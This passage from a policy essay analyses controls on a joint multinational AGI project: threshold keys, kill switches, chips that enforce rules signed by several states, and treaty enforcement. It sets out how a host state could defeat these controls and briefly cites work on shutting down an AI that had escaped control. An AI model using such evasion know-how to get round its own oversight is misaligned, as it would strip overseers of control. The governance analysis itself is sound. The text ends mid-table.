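The figures for two and three founders count separate mistakes made at any time in the same year. This overstates the danger because the mistakes would have to coincide to shut anything down, but it also understates the danger because a single faulty report could mislead several governments at once.

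Requiring two founders to agree looks like the best rule for a shutdown with no fixed end. The founders could also let any one of them stop the data centres for 72 hours, the same limit as the emergency pause. If each of nine founders had a 2% chance per year of stopping them wrongly, there would be 0.18 wrongful stops a year on average. At three days per stop, the project would lose about half a day a year.

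The harm from a wrongful shutdown depends mostly on who may restart the machines. As with the emergency pauses, neither the United States alone nor a single objecting founder should be able to decide this. Requiring the agreement of six of the nine founders is a sensible middle course, and the key scheme can enforce it. The switch would erase the decryption key from the machines, so the staff could not load the weights again until six founders had used their pieces of the key. This would not prevent a restart if the host had already made a readable copy of the weights.

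Switches should stop chips without destroying them. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the enclosure can be set to disable a chip permanently in response to tampering, but they deliberately leave no way to trigger this remotely, because a hacker could use it to ruin a data centre worth billions of dollars.

The host can defeat a simple switch by unplugging the cable that carries the signal. If the data centre instead runs only while it keeps receiving permission, cutting the cable stops it too, but it may also shut down by accident when too few founders are available. Suppose it needs fresh permission from six of the nine founders every week, and each is available with a probability of 0.9. The chance of failure is 0.8% in any one week, but the chance of at least one accidental shutdown over 52 weeks is 35%. Giving the founders a second, independent opportunity to answer before permission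 runs out reduces the yearly risk to about 0.4%. The chips themselves must also enforce the permission requirement, because a host that controls the building could bypass a switch on the power supply.

### Where to put the data centres

MacAskill would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founders' countries. If the project owned 200,000 H100s, the 100,000 outside the United States would provide more computing power than the other six G7 countries combined had in October 2025. Building that much would take time and a lot of electricity. According to Forethought, electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States.

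This division helps the partners more after a seizure than before it. If the United States took over the Texas site, the partners could still finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months with their own 100,000 chips, and they could use existing models if they held enough pieces of the keys to unlock them. The division would not stop the United States, which could add chips from its own companies to the ones it had seized.

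Spreading the compute over more countries also creates more places where someone can copy the weights. If all eight partners ran the full model, nine states would have readable weights on their territory. It would be safer to keep encrypted copies in all nine countries and run the most capable models at two or three sites. For the partners, the best host is a country with few chips of its own, such as New Zealand, because it could do much less with a stolen copy than the United States could. Washington would be unlikely to agree, and moving the project away from cheap power would be expensive.

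The internet provides a working example of keys that have international holders but are kept in national facilities. A single cryptographic key authenticates the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the key is stored in devices that can destroy it if they detect tampering. Volunteers from the technical community attend the ceremonies where staff use the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists volunteers from Trinidad and Tobago, the Netherlands, Morocco and Taiwan, among other places. A presentation by Ondřej Filip states that there are four ceremonies a year, each with at least three of the volunteers who serve as crypto officers.

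But both vaults are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California. The foreign volunteers can report what they see or refuse to take part, but they could not keep American officials out of the building. The arrangement works partly because stealing this key would gain the United States little and would damage trust in a system it also relies on. The weights of the first AGI would be much more tempting to steal. A joint project should therefore spread both its vaults and its key holders across several countries.

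### Forged signatures

An order to shut down a data centre is useful only if the machines can verify that it is genuine. They do this by checking digital signatures, and chips that follow rules set by several states would do the same. Each founder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The system is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

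On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

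The affected algorithms may include widely used signatures. The investor Nic Carter, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms. Most older signature systems rely on one of these problems being hard. If Carter is right, an attacker might eventually forge the signatures of six founders without stealing anything from them, and a data centre would carry out the forged order.

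Shamir's scheme has no such weakness, because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. In the clock example, Britain's piece fits all eleven possible secrets equally well, so even a faster computer or a better algorithm can't pick out the right one.

The methods around the scheme are more exposed:

- Combining six pieces puts the whole key on one machine. Another method by Shoup (2025) allows each holder to do part of the decryption separately, but its security depends on an assumption related to discrete logarithms.
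- The weights themselves need a cipher such as AES, the most widely used one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES, which does not affect systems in use.
- A spy could record pieces sent over the internet now and decrypt them once the encryption fails. Issuing new pieces would not help if the spy had six old ones, because they would still produce the same key. Diplomats should carry the pieces by hand.

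The announcement also shows how a dominant member could gain a private advantage. The two companies promptly told the US government what they had found and restricted access to the details. Such secrecy is sensible while people are still using the weak algorithms, but in a joint project it could mean that one member knows for months how to forge its partners' signatures. The treaty should require any member that learns of such a weakness to tell the officials who manage the other founders' keys.

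Post-quantum signatures are the obvious replacement, but they may not be secure either. On 30 November, in separate work, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that an independent group of 21 cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Anthropic nonetheless became less confident about such mathematics in the long term. The result also matters for computing on encrypted weights, which usually relies on similar mathematics. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for alternative building blocks for such computing, "at least as a backup".

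NIST also approved a backup signature scheme, SLH-DSA, which rests on different mathematics, in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable (techUK, *NIST publishes Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*). A data centre could require both signatures on every order, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The extra work would hardly matter for a switch that governments might use once in several years.

The founders need to decide this before they buy the hardware. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that some devices' built-in signature checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. If a kill switch accepted only an old type of signature and somebody learned to forge it, the founders might have to replace the device in every data centre, including those in Texas, where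 they would need the host's permission to enter.

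## Chips that obey rules signed by several states

A kill switch stops everything in a data centre, including work that nobody objects to. Chips with built-in rules could keep running the models that hospitals use but block an unapproved training run. The same rules could cover a member's national data centres as well as the project's own. Petrie and colleagues call such hardware a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It uses the sealed enclosure they proposed for protecting weights. The second processor inside the enclosure, the guarantee processor, checks the rules.

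### Proving and refusing

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, so all data and instructions pass through it. It holds a secret key that it uses to sign statements about what the chip has done. Processors in different enclosures can exchange signed messages and add up the work of many chips. If 100,000 chips take part in a training run, their guarantee processors can confirm that the total stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. Breaking the enclosure wipes the key, so the processor can no longer sign anything.

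Governments could use flexHEGs only for verification. Owners could then run whatever they liked, and other members would ask for proof and retaliate politically if they didn't get it. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could enforce the rules by blocking forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report on the engineering, explain that enforcement needs a stronger enclosure. Verification only requires that tampering with many devices leaves traces. Traces wouldn't deter a government that has decided to break the agreement openly, so for enforcement the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone bypasses the rules.

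A chip can enforce only what it can check. It can easily check the total FLOP used in a training run, but often can't check whether the resulting model is dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that harm may depend on how people use the model. For example, a chip can't determine whether the software flaws a model finds will be repaired or attacked. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips block a few especially risky kinds of training outright, and that developers share test results for other powerful models. A flexHEG would be well suited to enforcing MacAskill's limit on training runs, but not his ban on models that are secretly loyal to one state.

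### Signing, expiry and extension

The rules have to change as AI does, so the members need a safe way to update them. Aarne and Petrie propose a simple procedure:

1. The manufacturer stores the public keys of a few approvers in each guarantee processor. An approver is a state or group of states that must sign a change before the chips accept it.
2. All the approvers sign each new rule set.
3. Each rule set expires, for example after three months, and a clock inside the device keeps track. A chip without a valid rule set stops working.
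4. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rule set.

Because each rule set expires, owners have to install new ones. Members could instead ask one another to prove which version their chips were running, but an owner could give the proof and then reinstall the old version. If the chips prevented this, a state could still wait until everyone else had installed stricter rules and become the only one able to break them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rule sets might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

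Without extensions, any approver could force concessions from the others by refusing to sign new rules. Suppose the current rules expire on 31 March and one approver refuses to sign new ones until it gets a larger share of the project's profits. On 1 April every chip under the agreement stops, including those that hospitals depend on. The threat is worst if that approver has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it can keep computing while everyone else's chips are stopped.

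If a single approver can extend the old rules, nobody can stop the chips by refusing to sign, but an approver can cheat. Suppose that in March all the founders agree to lower the limit on training runs from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States signs the new rules, secretly signs a three-month extension of the old ones, and installs the extension on 100,000 H100s in a military data centre. Nothing in those chips shows that newer rules exist. At half their peak speed, they can perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the new limit.

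Requiring more signatures for an extension makes cheating harder but hostage-taking easier. If each of the nine founders is an approver, the numbers are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Founders who can stop the chips by refusing | Founders who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

The last two columns always add up to ten, so no choice protects fully against both dangers. The United States and its four intelligence partners could supply five signatures without telling the chip countries, so requiring five is less balanced than it looks. If six were required, at least one chip country would have to join the deception, but four founders could stop the chips, the same number that can block a major decision under the six-of-nine rule.

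Aarne and Petrie expect fewer approvers than this, mostly major states, with smaller countries sharing a signature. If the project had three approvers (the United States, the intelligence partners and the chip countries), any two would form a majority and could threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to demand more safety or fairer sharing of benefits.

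They also suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which rule set they were running and be unable to return to an older one. A state that wanted to cheat might then claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. To deter such false claims, each chip could also need an operating licence, which the other members would refuse to renew for chips reported lost.

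If one government issued the licences, it could switch off a partner's chips whenever it liked. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. But then the United States could license its own missing chips. Requiring signatures from four of the eight founders other than the owner would prevent this, though any five of those eight could still disable the owner's chips by refusing to sign.

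The other technical remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting rule sets or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research. At a minimum, the other approvers would have to watch the device create the key, because an approver who had a copy elsewhere could use it to sign anything.

### A veto for each approver

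Aarne and Petrie build their proposal around approvers, each with a veto over new rules, rather than k-of-n voting. Their main worry is abuse by a majority. If six of nine states could rewrite the rules, they could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one of the other three, perhaps to force it to share technology. Nobody knows how to write a technical test that would reliably reject such a rule. A major state would therefore demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would make it an approver in all but name. (Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, but it takes one more.)

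The drawback of these vetoes is that the government most willing to take risks sets the standard. Suppose a model fails an alarming test, and seven founders want to lower the limit on training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP. Japan would accept 10²⁶, and the United States wants to keep 10²⁷. The limit stays at 10²⁷ if all nine must sign, but falls to 10²⁵ if six votes are enough. Adding a government whose approval is required can't make new restrictions easier to pass, and it will make them harder to pass if that government tolerates more risk than the others. It also slows agreement.

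Giving every approver a veto works particularly badly in a joint project with a dominant member. The partners want rules in the chips largely to restrain the United States, which as an approver could block each new restriction on itself. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that letting a supermajority overrule a single state could help guard against concentration of power. They think states might accept this if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be outvoted, but in MacAskill's project the United States could guess that it would be the one.

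The United States would probably insist on a veto, so its partners would have to get the restrictions they most wanted into the first rule set. After that, their main leverage would come when the rules needed extending. If the United States vetoed a stricter limit, four founders could refuse to extend the old rules, and the chips would stop working, including American ones. This would hurt the partners too, and it would hurt the United States less if it still had a large stock of ordinary chips without guarantee processors.

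### Rules for a deadlock

If the approvers disagree, the chips could revert to a fallback rule set that permanently allows a limited range of work, rather than stop completely. For example, small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, and models that the authorities had once approved as safe could keep running. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take these uses away.

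With a fallback, a deadlock would halt frontier research but not hospital services, so an approver would gain less by demanding money under threat of a shutdown. Four founders who sincerely wanted to stop a dangerous project would also find it easier to refuse an extension, because refusing would do less damage to their own countries. States might accept k-of-n voting more readily if an outvoted member could reject the new rules and use the fallback. But Aarne and Petrie think a fallback would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

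Another option is to let the rules become looser but never stricter. Engineers could do this by making updates optional, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. Owners would never have to fear new demands, but nobody could make them fix a security flaw or stop a practice that turned out to be dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie think this approach might make sense after a major accident, if governments agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but disagreed about how dangerous. The first rules would ban all computation above a moderate size, and the approvers would then permit one kind of work after another. At first the new chips would only run approved models, and research would move to them as the rules loosened. But the approvers could not lower the size limit later, even as better methods let people do more within it.

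The power to stop the whole industry may also be an advantage. AI development could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major stakeholders consent. Aarne and Petrie find this most feasible if governments can separate research chips from chips that run finished models, so that a veto stops only research.

The weakness of this argument is that an approver could use its veto for reasons other than safety, such as to win a trade concession or to hold back the leaders after falling behind. Countries without an approver's key would have no veto. Still, a government that took the risk of extinction seriously could reasonably prefer occasional stoppages for bad reasons to having no way to stop the industry.

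### Who makes the chips

All these rules depend on the guarantee processor working as described in its published design. The US government could press an American chip designer to hide a flaw in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Companies also neglect security on their own, because they are rushed and most buyers can't judge how secure a chip is.

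The members could start with an open-source security chip, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and have experts from each country review it. Suspicious governments might insist on designing a new one together, with the engineers justifying every choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think a joint design would be most useful for the enclosure. Experts can check code and circuit logic with mathematical proofs, but they have no equally well-established way to check a physical barrier.

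Two blocs of states that can't work together could instead each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If the processors' outputs differed, the device would lock. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. If one processor had a hidden flaw that let forbidden work through, the other would still block it. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the two blocs didn't collude.

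Doubling the processors does not protect against a flaw that blocks permitted work, because either one can lock the device by disagreeing with the other. Each bloc could therefore build in a hidden kill switch. Doubling would also add to the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think that an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% would not make the approach unworkable. On a $20.6 billion cluster, the forecast for 2028, overhead would rise from about $1 billion to $2 billion. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an acceptable increase is 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it and 20% with high-level support, so doubled components would need strong government backing.

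Even a perfect design helps only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie would lock some manufacturing machines to the approved design and station representatives of each bloc in the factories. Chips would go to testing centres, and finished devices to customers, at random, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors would also thoroughly test about one in 1,000 finished devices and compare the insides of at least some of these with the design.

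At that rate, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 were altered, but only a 0.1% chance if just one were. A state would need many altered devices for a large secret training run, whereas one might be enough to extract a model's weights. Sampling therefore protects the limit on training much better than the weights. Random delivery wouldn't help much against the United States, because half of the project's devices would go there anyway.

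### The hardware in December 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. A counter that tracks a chip's operations and can't be falsified by the chip's owner still requires research, and no working prototype exists. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it. Ansari thinks they might be adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, but not for a treaty between rivals.

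Some of the components for such chips already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* reports that a chip can already prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates, and can show which code is running in a protected area. *GuardAIn* describes a prototype on a Huawei Ascend 910A that checks a model's computation before it begins, using only firmware changes. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a planned military prototype that would check whether its surroundings were safe before switching on an Nvidia chip. These systems protect secret data and models. An international version would also need signatures from several governments and an enclosure that could withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

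Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before most of the big data centres planned for this decade were built. That goal now looks unachievable for built-in hardware. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that engineers have to include the protections before a design goes to the factory, so manufacturers can't add them at the last minute.

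Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into the chip instead of a central guarantee processor. Each block would check a licence and control part of the chip's circuits. Ansari puts each block at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, whereas a flexHEG has a single point of failure. But in the version Ansari describes, the blocks check an older type of signature, with keys in memory that nobody can rewrite, so owners would have to replace the chips if somebody learned to forge the signature.

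The options are weaker for chips already in data centres. Engineers could change the firmware so that a chip needed regular permission to run, but an attacker with physical access might defeat this by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature. Engineers could also replace the chip's network card with one that monitors traffic.

Other proposals would not change the chips. Cankaya and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, would use optical splitters to copy the signals in a data centre's cables, avoiding the need for a processor that both sides trust. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system for existing hardware in which operators would commit to records of their work in advance, and several different trusted machines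 would repeat a random sample of it. The design has not yet been tested in a laboratory.

These add-ons can show that someone broke a rule, but they can't block the work by themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say it is still unclear whether external checks can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. Where checks leave doubt, they would have inspectors make sure the chips stay switched off. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements they compared, seven rely on inspectors at the site, four on verification inside the chip and three on licences in its firmware. A joint project would also have to depend mostly on inspectors for at least its first few years.

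American law is moving faster than the hardware, but it doesn't help the partners much. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad be tracked or the inventory monitored. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report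 where their chips are.

This would help Washington find its partners' chips without giving the partners any information about chips in Texas. The act also provides only for tracking chips, not for disabling them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to check an operating licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If an American agency issued the licences and the law covered exports, the partners' half of the project's compute would run only as long as Washington kept renewing its licences.

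## When the dominant member breaks the agreement

In June 1946, the United States proposed an atomic agreement under which no country could veto its own punishment, and the Soviet Union refused it. A joint AI project has the same enforcement problem, because inspections and chip rules can expose or slow a breach, but someone still has to make the offender stop.

### The Baruch Plan

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces American delegate Bernard Baruch's speech presenting the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium, run all dangerous atomic plants, and license and inspect everything else. It would spread its plants around the world. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of these plants, and perhaps less if it had prepared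 in secret.

Punishment therefore had to be quick, but any of the five great powers could veto it under the UN Charter. Baruch wanted to abolish that veto for atomic violations, warning that "to delay may be to die". According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the American report the plan drew on had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

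The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the whole control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that the plan would give one country a monopoly and postpone the ban indefinitely. He also said that the veto proposals amounted to revising the Charter, according to the Australian Delegation to the United Nations' *Cablegram UN1072* (1946).

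The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A vote to punish the Soviet Union might have gone much the same way, so the Soviets had good reason to keep their veto. The plan got no further, because they could also veto it in the Security Council.

A different voting rule might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had its veto. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb.

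In 1946 the United States, then the dominant power, could offer to give up the veto because it had the only atomic bombs and most of the votes. In a joint AI project, it would be the member its partners most wanted to restrain, so it would have the same reasons to keep a veto that the Soviet Union had in 1946. Abolishing the veto wouldn't have been enough to restrain the United States, because a majority that found it in breach in 1947 would have had to punish the only country with atomic bombs.

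### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie also modelled when a state would keep an AI agreement. In their model, two blocs have agreed to restrain their AI development, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one bloc discovers that the other has broken it, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race to develop AI.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. If they race, there is a probability P of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If they avoid one, the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability W and gets a prize worth U. The loser gets nothing. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth U × (1 − P) × W on average, and the agreement is stable if

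U × (1 − P) × W < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and P = 0.1 as reasonable values. W must then stay below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A government would need odds of roughly three to one in its favour before it gained by cheating.

If the danger is great enough, even a government that is certain to win does worse by cheating than by keeping the agreement. When W = 1, cheating is worse if U × (1 − P) < 1, so P must be greater than 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, that threshold is one third.

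| Value of winning (U) | Limit on W if P = 5% | Limit on W if P = 10% | Limit on W if P = 30% | Breaking never pays if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 67% |

The result depends heavily on U. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. For a state that is content with what it has, U is close to 1. For one that values every extra bit of territory and wealth equally, U could be anywhere from 2 to 10. If the United States owned 52% of a joint project and valued every extra bit of it equally, U would be 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. At P = 0.1, it would then break the agreement if its chance of winning were above 58%.

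For P, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. But a government acts on its own estimate, and a president who put the risk at 1% would need only a 67% chance of winning.

### A stronger player

The assumption that the two sides are equal is the one that least suits a joint project. Aarne and Petrie also consider a leader with an 80% chance of winning, and think it might still join an agreement. With U = 1.5, P would have to be above 17%, or above 30% if the leader's chance were 95%.

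Suppose the United States has a 95% chance and P is 10%. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.28, or 28% more than keeping it. The partners can close this gap by making the agreement more attractive, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side offer concessions. The American majority in MacAskill's plan is a concession of this kind. The partners can instead threaten a punishment that would cost the United States at least 0.28. If the US government thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will carry out the threat, the punishment has to be twice as large.

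Two other assumptions make the agreement look safer than it is. Aarne and Petrie assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, but most governments would presumably rather live under a rival's dominance than be wiped out. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on W in the equal case falls from 0.74 to 0.68. They also treat P as fixed, although they admit a state with a long lead could spend some of it on safety. This matters most for a project that has just built and tested its first AGI. The host might then put the remaining danger at 2%, and breaking the agreement would be worth 40% more than keeping it.

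The model also leaves out small breaches. If a government refused one inspection or ran one unapproved test, its partners would be unlikely to abandon the project. A dominant member that expected this could move far from the agreement through a series of small breaches.

### Finding out and responding

Between equal blocs, fast detection is the best protection. If inspectors expose a breach at once, neither side gets a head start and W stays near one half, but a breach that goes unnoticed for months, as the Medicare breach did, can give the side that cheated a long lead.

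Detection helps less against a dominant member, because it removes only the head start gained in secret. The United States would still have far more chips than its partners after the inspectors reported. If perfect inspection cut the country's chance of winning from 95% to 90%, breaking the agreement would still be worth 1.2. The partners need early detection mostly because their leverage weakens as the breach continues.

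How quickly the others can respond also depends on the type of agreement. Under verification alone, they can drop the limits on the day they discover a breach. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has found a way around them can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted. The rivals then have to find their own way around the rules, because a cheating state with a veto can refuse to sign new ones. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a breach lasting only hours could be decisive.

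That conclusion may not hold for a joint project. The partners have so few chips that being free to race immediately is worth little to them. They gain more from rules that the United States can't simply ignore. To break them, it would have to find a flaw or stockpile unrestricted chips, and stockpiling would take time and might attract notice. The founders could reduce the remaining risk by writing the first rule set so that any six of the eight partners could lift the limits on their own chips after a serious breach.

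### Supply, trade and staff

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement between rivals doesn't need trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the penalties are severe enough to deter it. MacAskill lists several penalties that other countries could impose on the United States. He meant them as threats to make it join the project, but most could also punish it for breaking the rules.

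The best-known response is to stop supplying chips and the machines that make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on AI servers. A shortage that delayed construction would therefore hurt more than most trade measures. But it would not affect the chips already installed, which are enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within weeks.

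The partners also control less of the supply than it seems. The Netherlands could stop exports of the most advanced lithography machines by itself, but Taiwan, which makes most of the processors, isn't a founding member in MacAskill's plan. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over access to technology and security guarantees. The United States could offer one of them a good deal to keep supplies coming. MacAskill also mentions that the partners could threaten to supply China instead, but American allies would find that threat hard to carry out.

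An embargo might keep some force even against a much stronger AI, because a factory takes time to build however good the design is. The length of that delay is uncertain, and it might be far shorter than it is today if the AI could direct robots to do the construction.

Trade sanctions can start within days when governments agree, as the EU's did after Russia invaded Ukraine, but take much longer to do serious damage. They would also invite retaliation. The United States could cut its partners off from its models, as it cut off all foreigners in June 2026, and the partners' hospitals might suffer before American companies did. The threat to close markets to American AI products gets weaker as the products get better, because countries that refuse them give up more.

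Partner countries could order their citizens to leave American AI projects. They could issue the order in a day, but they couldn't make people obey it, and the United States could offer residence to anyone who stayed. A walkout would hurt the projects while people still direct the research, but it would achieve almost nothing after AGI, which could do the work of the people who left.

The partners can act fastest at their own sites, which would hold half of the project's chips, but only if their laws allow it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. The realistic route was through the courts. In two recent cases, backup power had also kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Partner governments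 should check whether they would have the same problems and pass any laws they need before the chips arrive.

Shutting these sites would also deprive the partners of their best counterweight to the United States. If it has broken away with its own chips, it no longer needs the ones in Japan or Germany. The partners would do better to cut its access to their sites and keep using the chips themselves.

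### Mutually assured compute destruction

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a much more drastic deterrent. Its "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let many companies catch up with the leaders. To keep either side from breaking the deal, each country would be able to destroy the other's new AI chips, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

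In the plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's machines without bloodshed or a world war. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop sending permission and bomb the buildings in Mongolia.

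The deal needs such a threat because chips would keep accumulating while governments held back better software. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030. If the deal collapsed, AI systems could use all of it to improve their own software. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that such an "intelligence explosion" goes 6 times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio holds when compute increases, 100 times the compute would make it 36 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about ten days and be over before the 11-day challenge inspection worked out earlier was finished.

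Davidson doubts that either country could detect a breach and destroy the machines in time. The country breaking the agreement could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, send troops to defend its data centres, and copy the model weights elsewhere before the other country bombed the data centres.

An even bigger problem is that the victim may not want to carry out the threat. A country that destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own, so each has a reason to hold back. The same restraint between nuclear powers keeps the peace, but here it would let the cheat go ahead. Destruction might also hurt the country that ordered it more than the one it punished. In Davidson's reading of the plan, the United States would have about twice China's compute in 2040, but about ten times as much if only the older chips in storage survived.

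A joint project would have the same problem. If its members destroyed all of its compute, each would be left with its national stock, and the American stock is many times larger than the others. The partners would have used up their strongest weapon and become weaker relative to the United States. They would still have a reason to destroy the compute if they believed that the American project was about to lose control of its AI.

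The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) adds that nobody would know exactly when to act. Unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect, a dangerous step in AI research may be visible only to experts who disagree with one another. A leader could also start the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as calculating that the other country's economy depends more on AI. Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before that point, except bargaining between the two presidents. One of the plan's creators replied that they had deliberately left the structure loose and would welcome a better one. A joint project with voting rules and short pauses would at least have intermediate steps.

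Davidson suggests overcoming hesitation by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. This seems too risky, since one false alarm could wreck much of the economy. Automatic penalties that members can reverse, such as withholding permission for 72 hours, make more sense.

| Means of pressure | When it starts to work | What it does to a breach under way | Against far stronger AI |
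|---|---|---|---|
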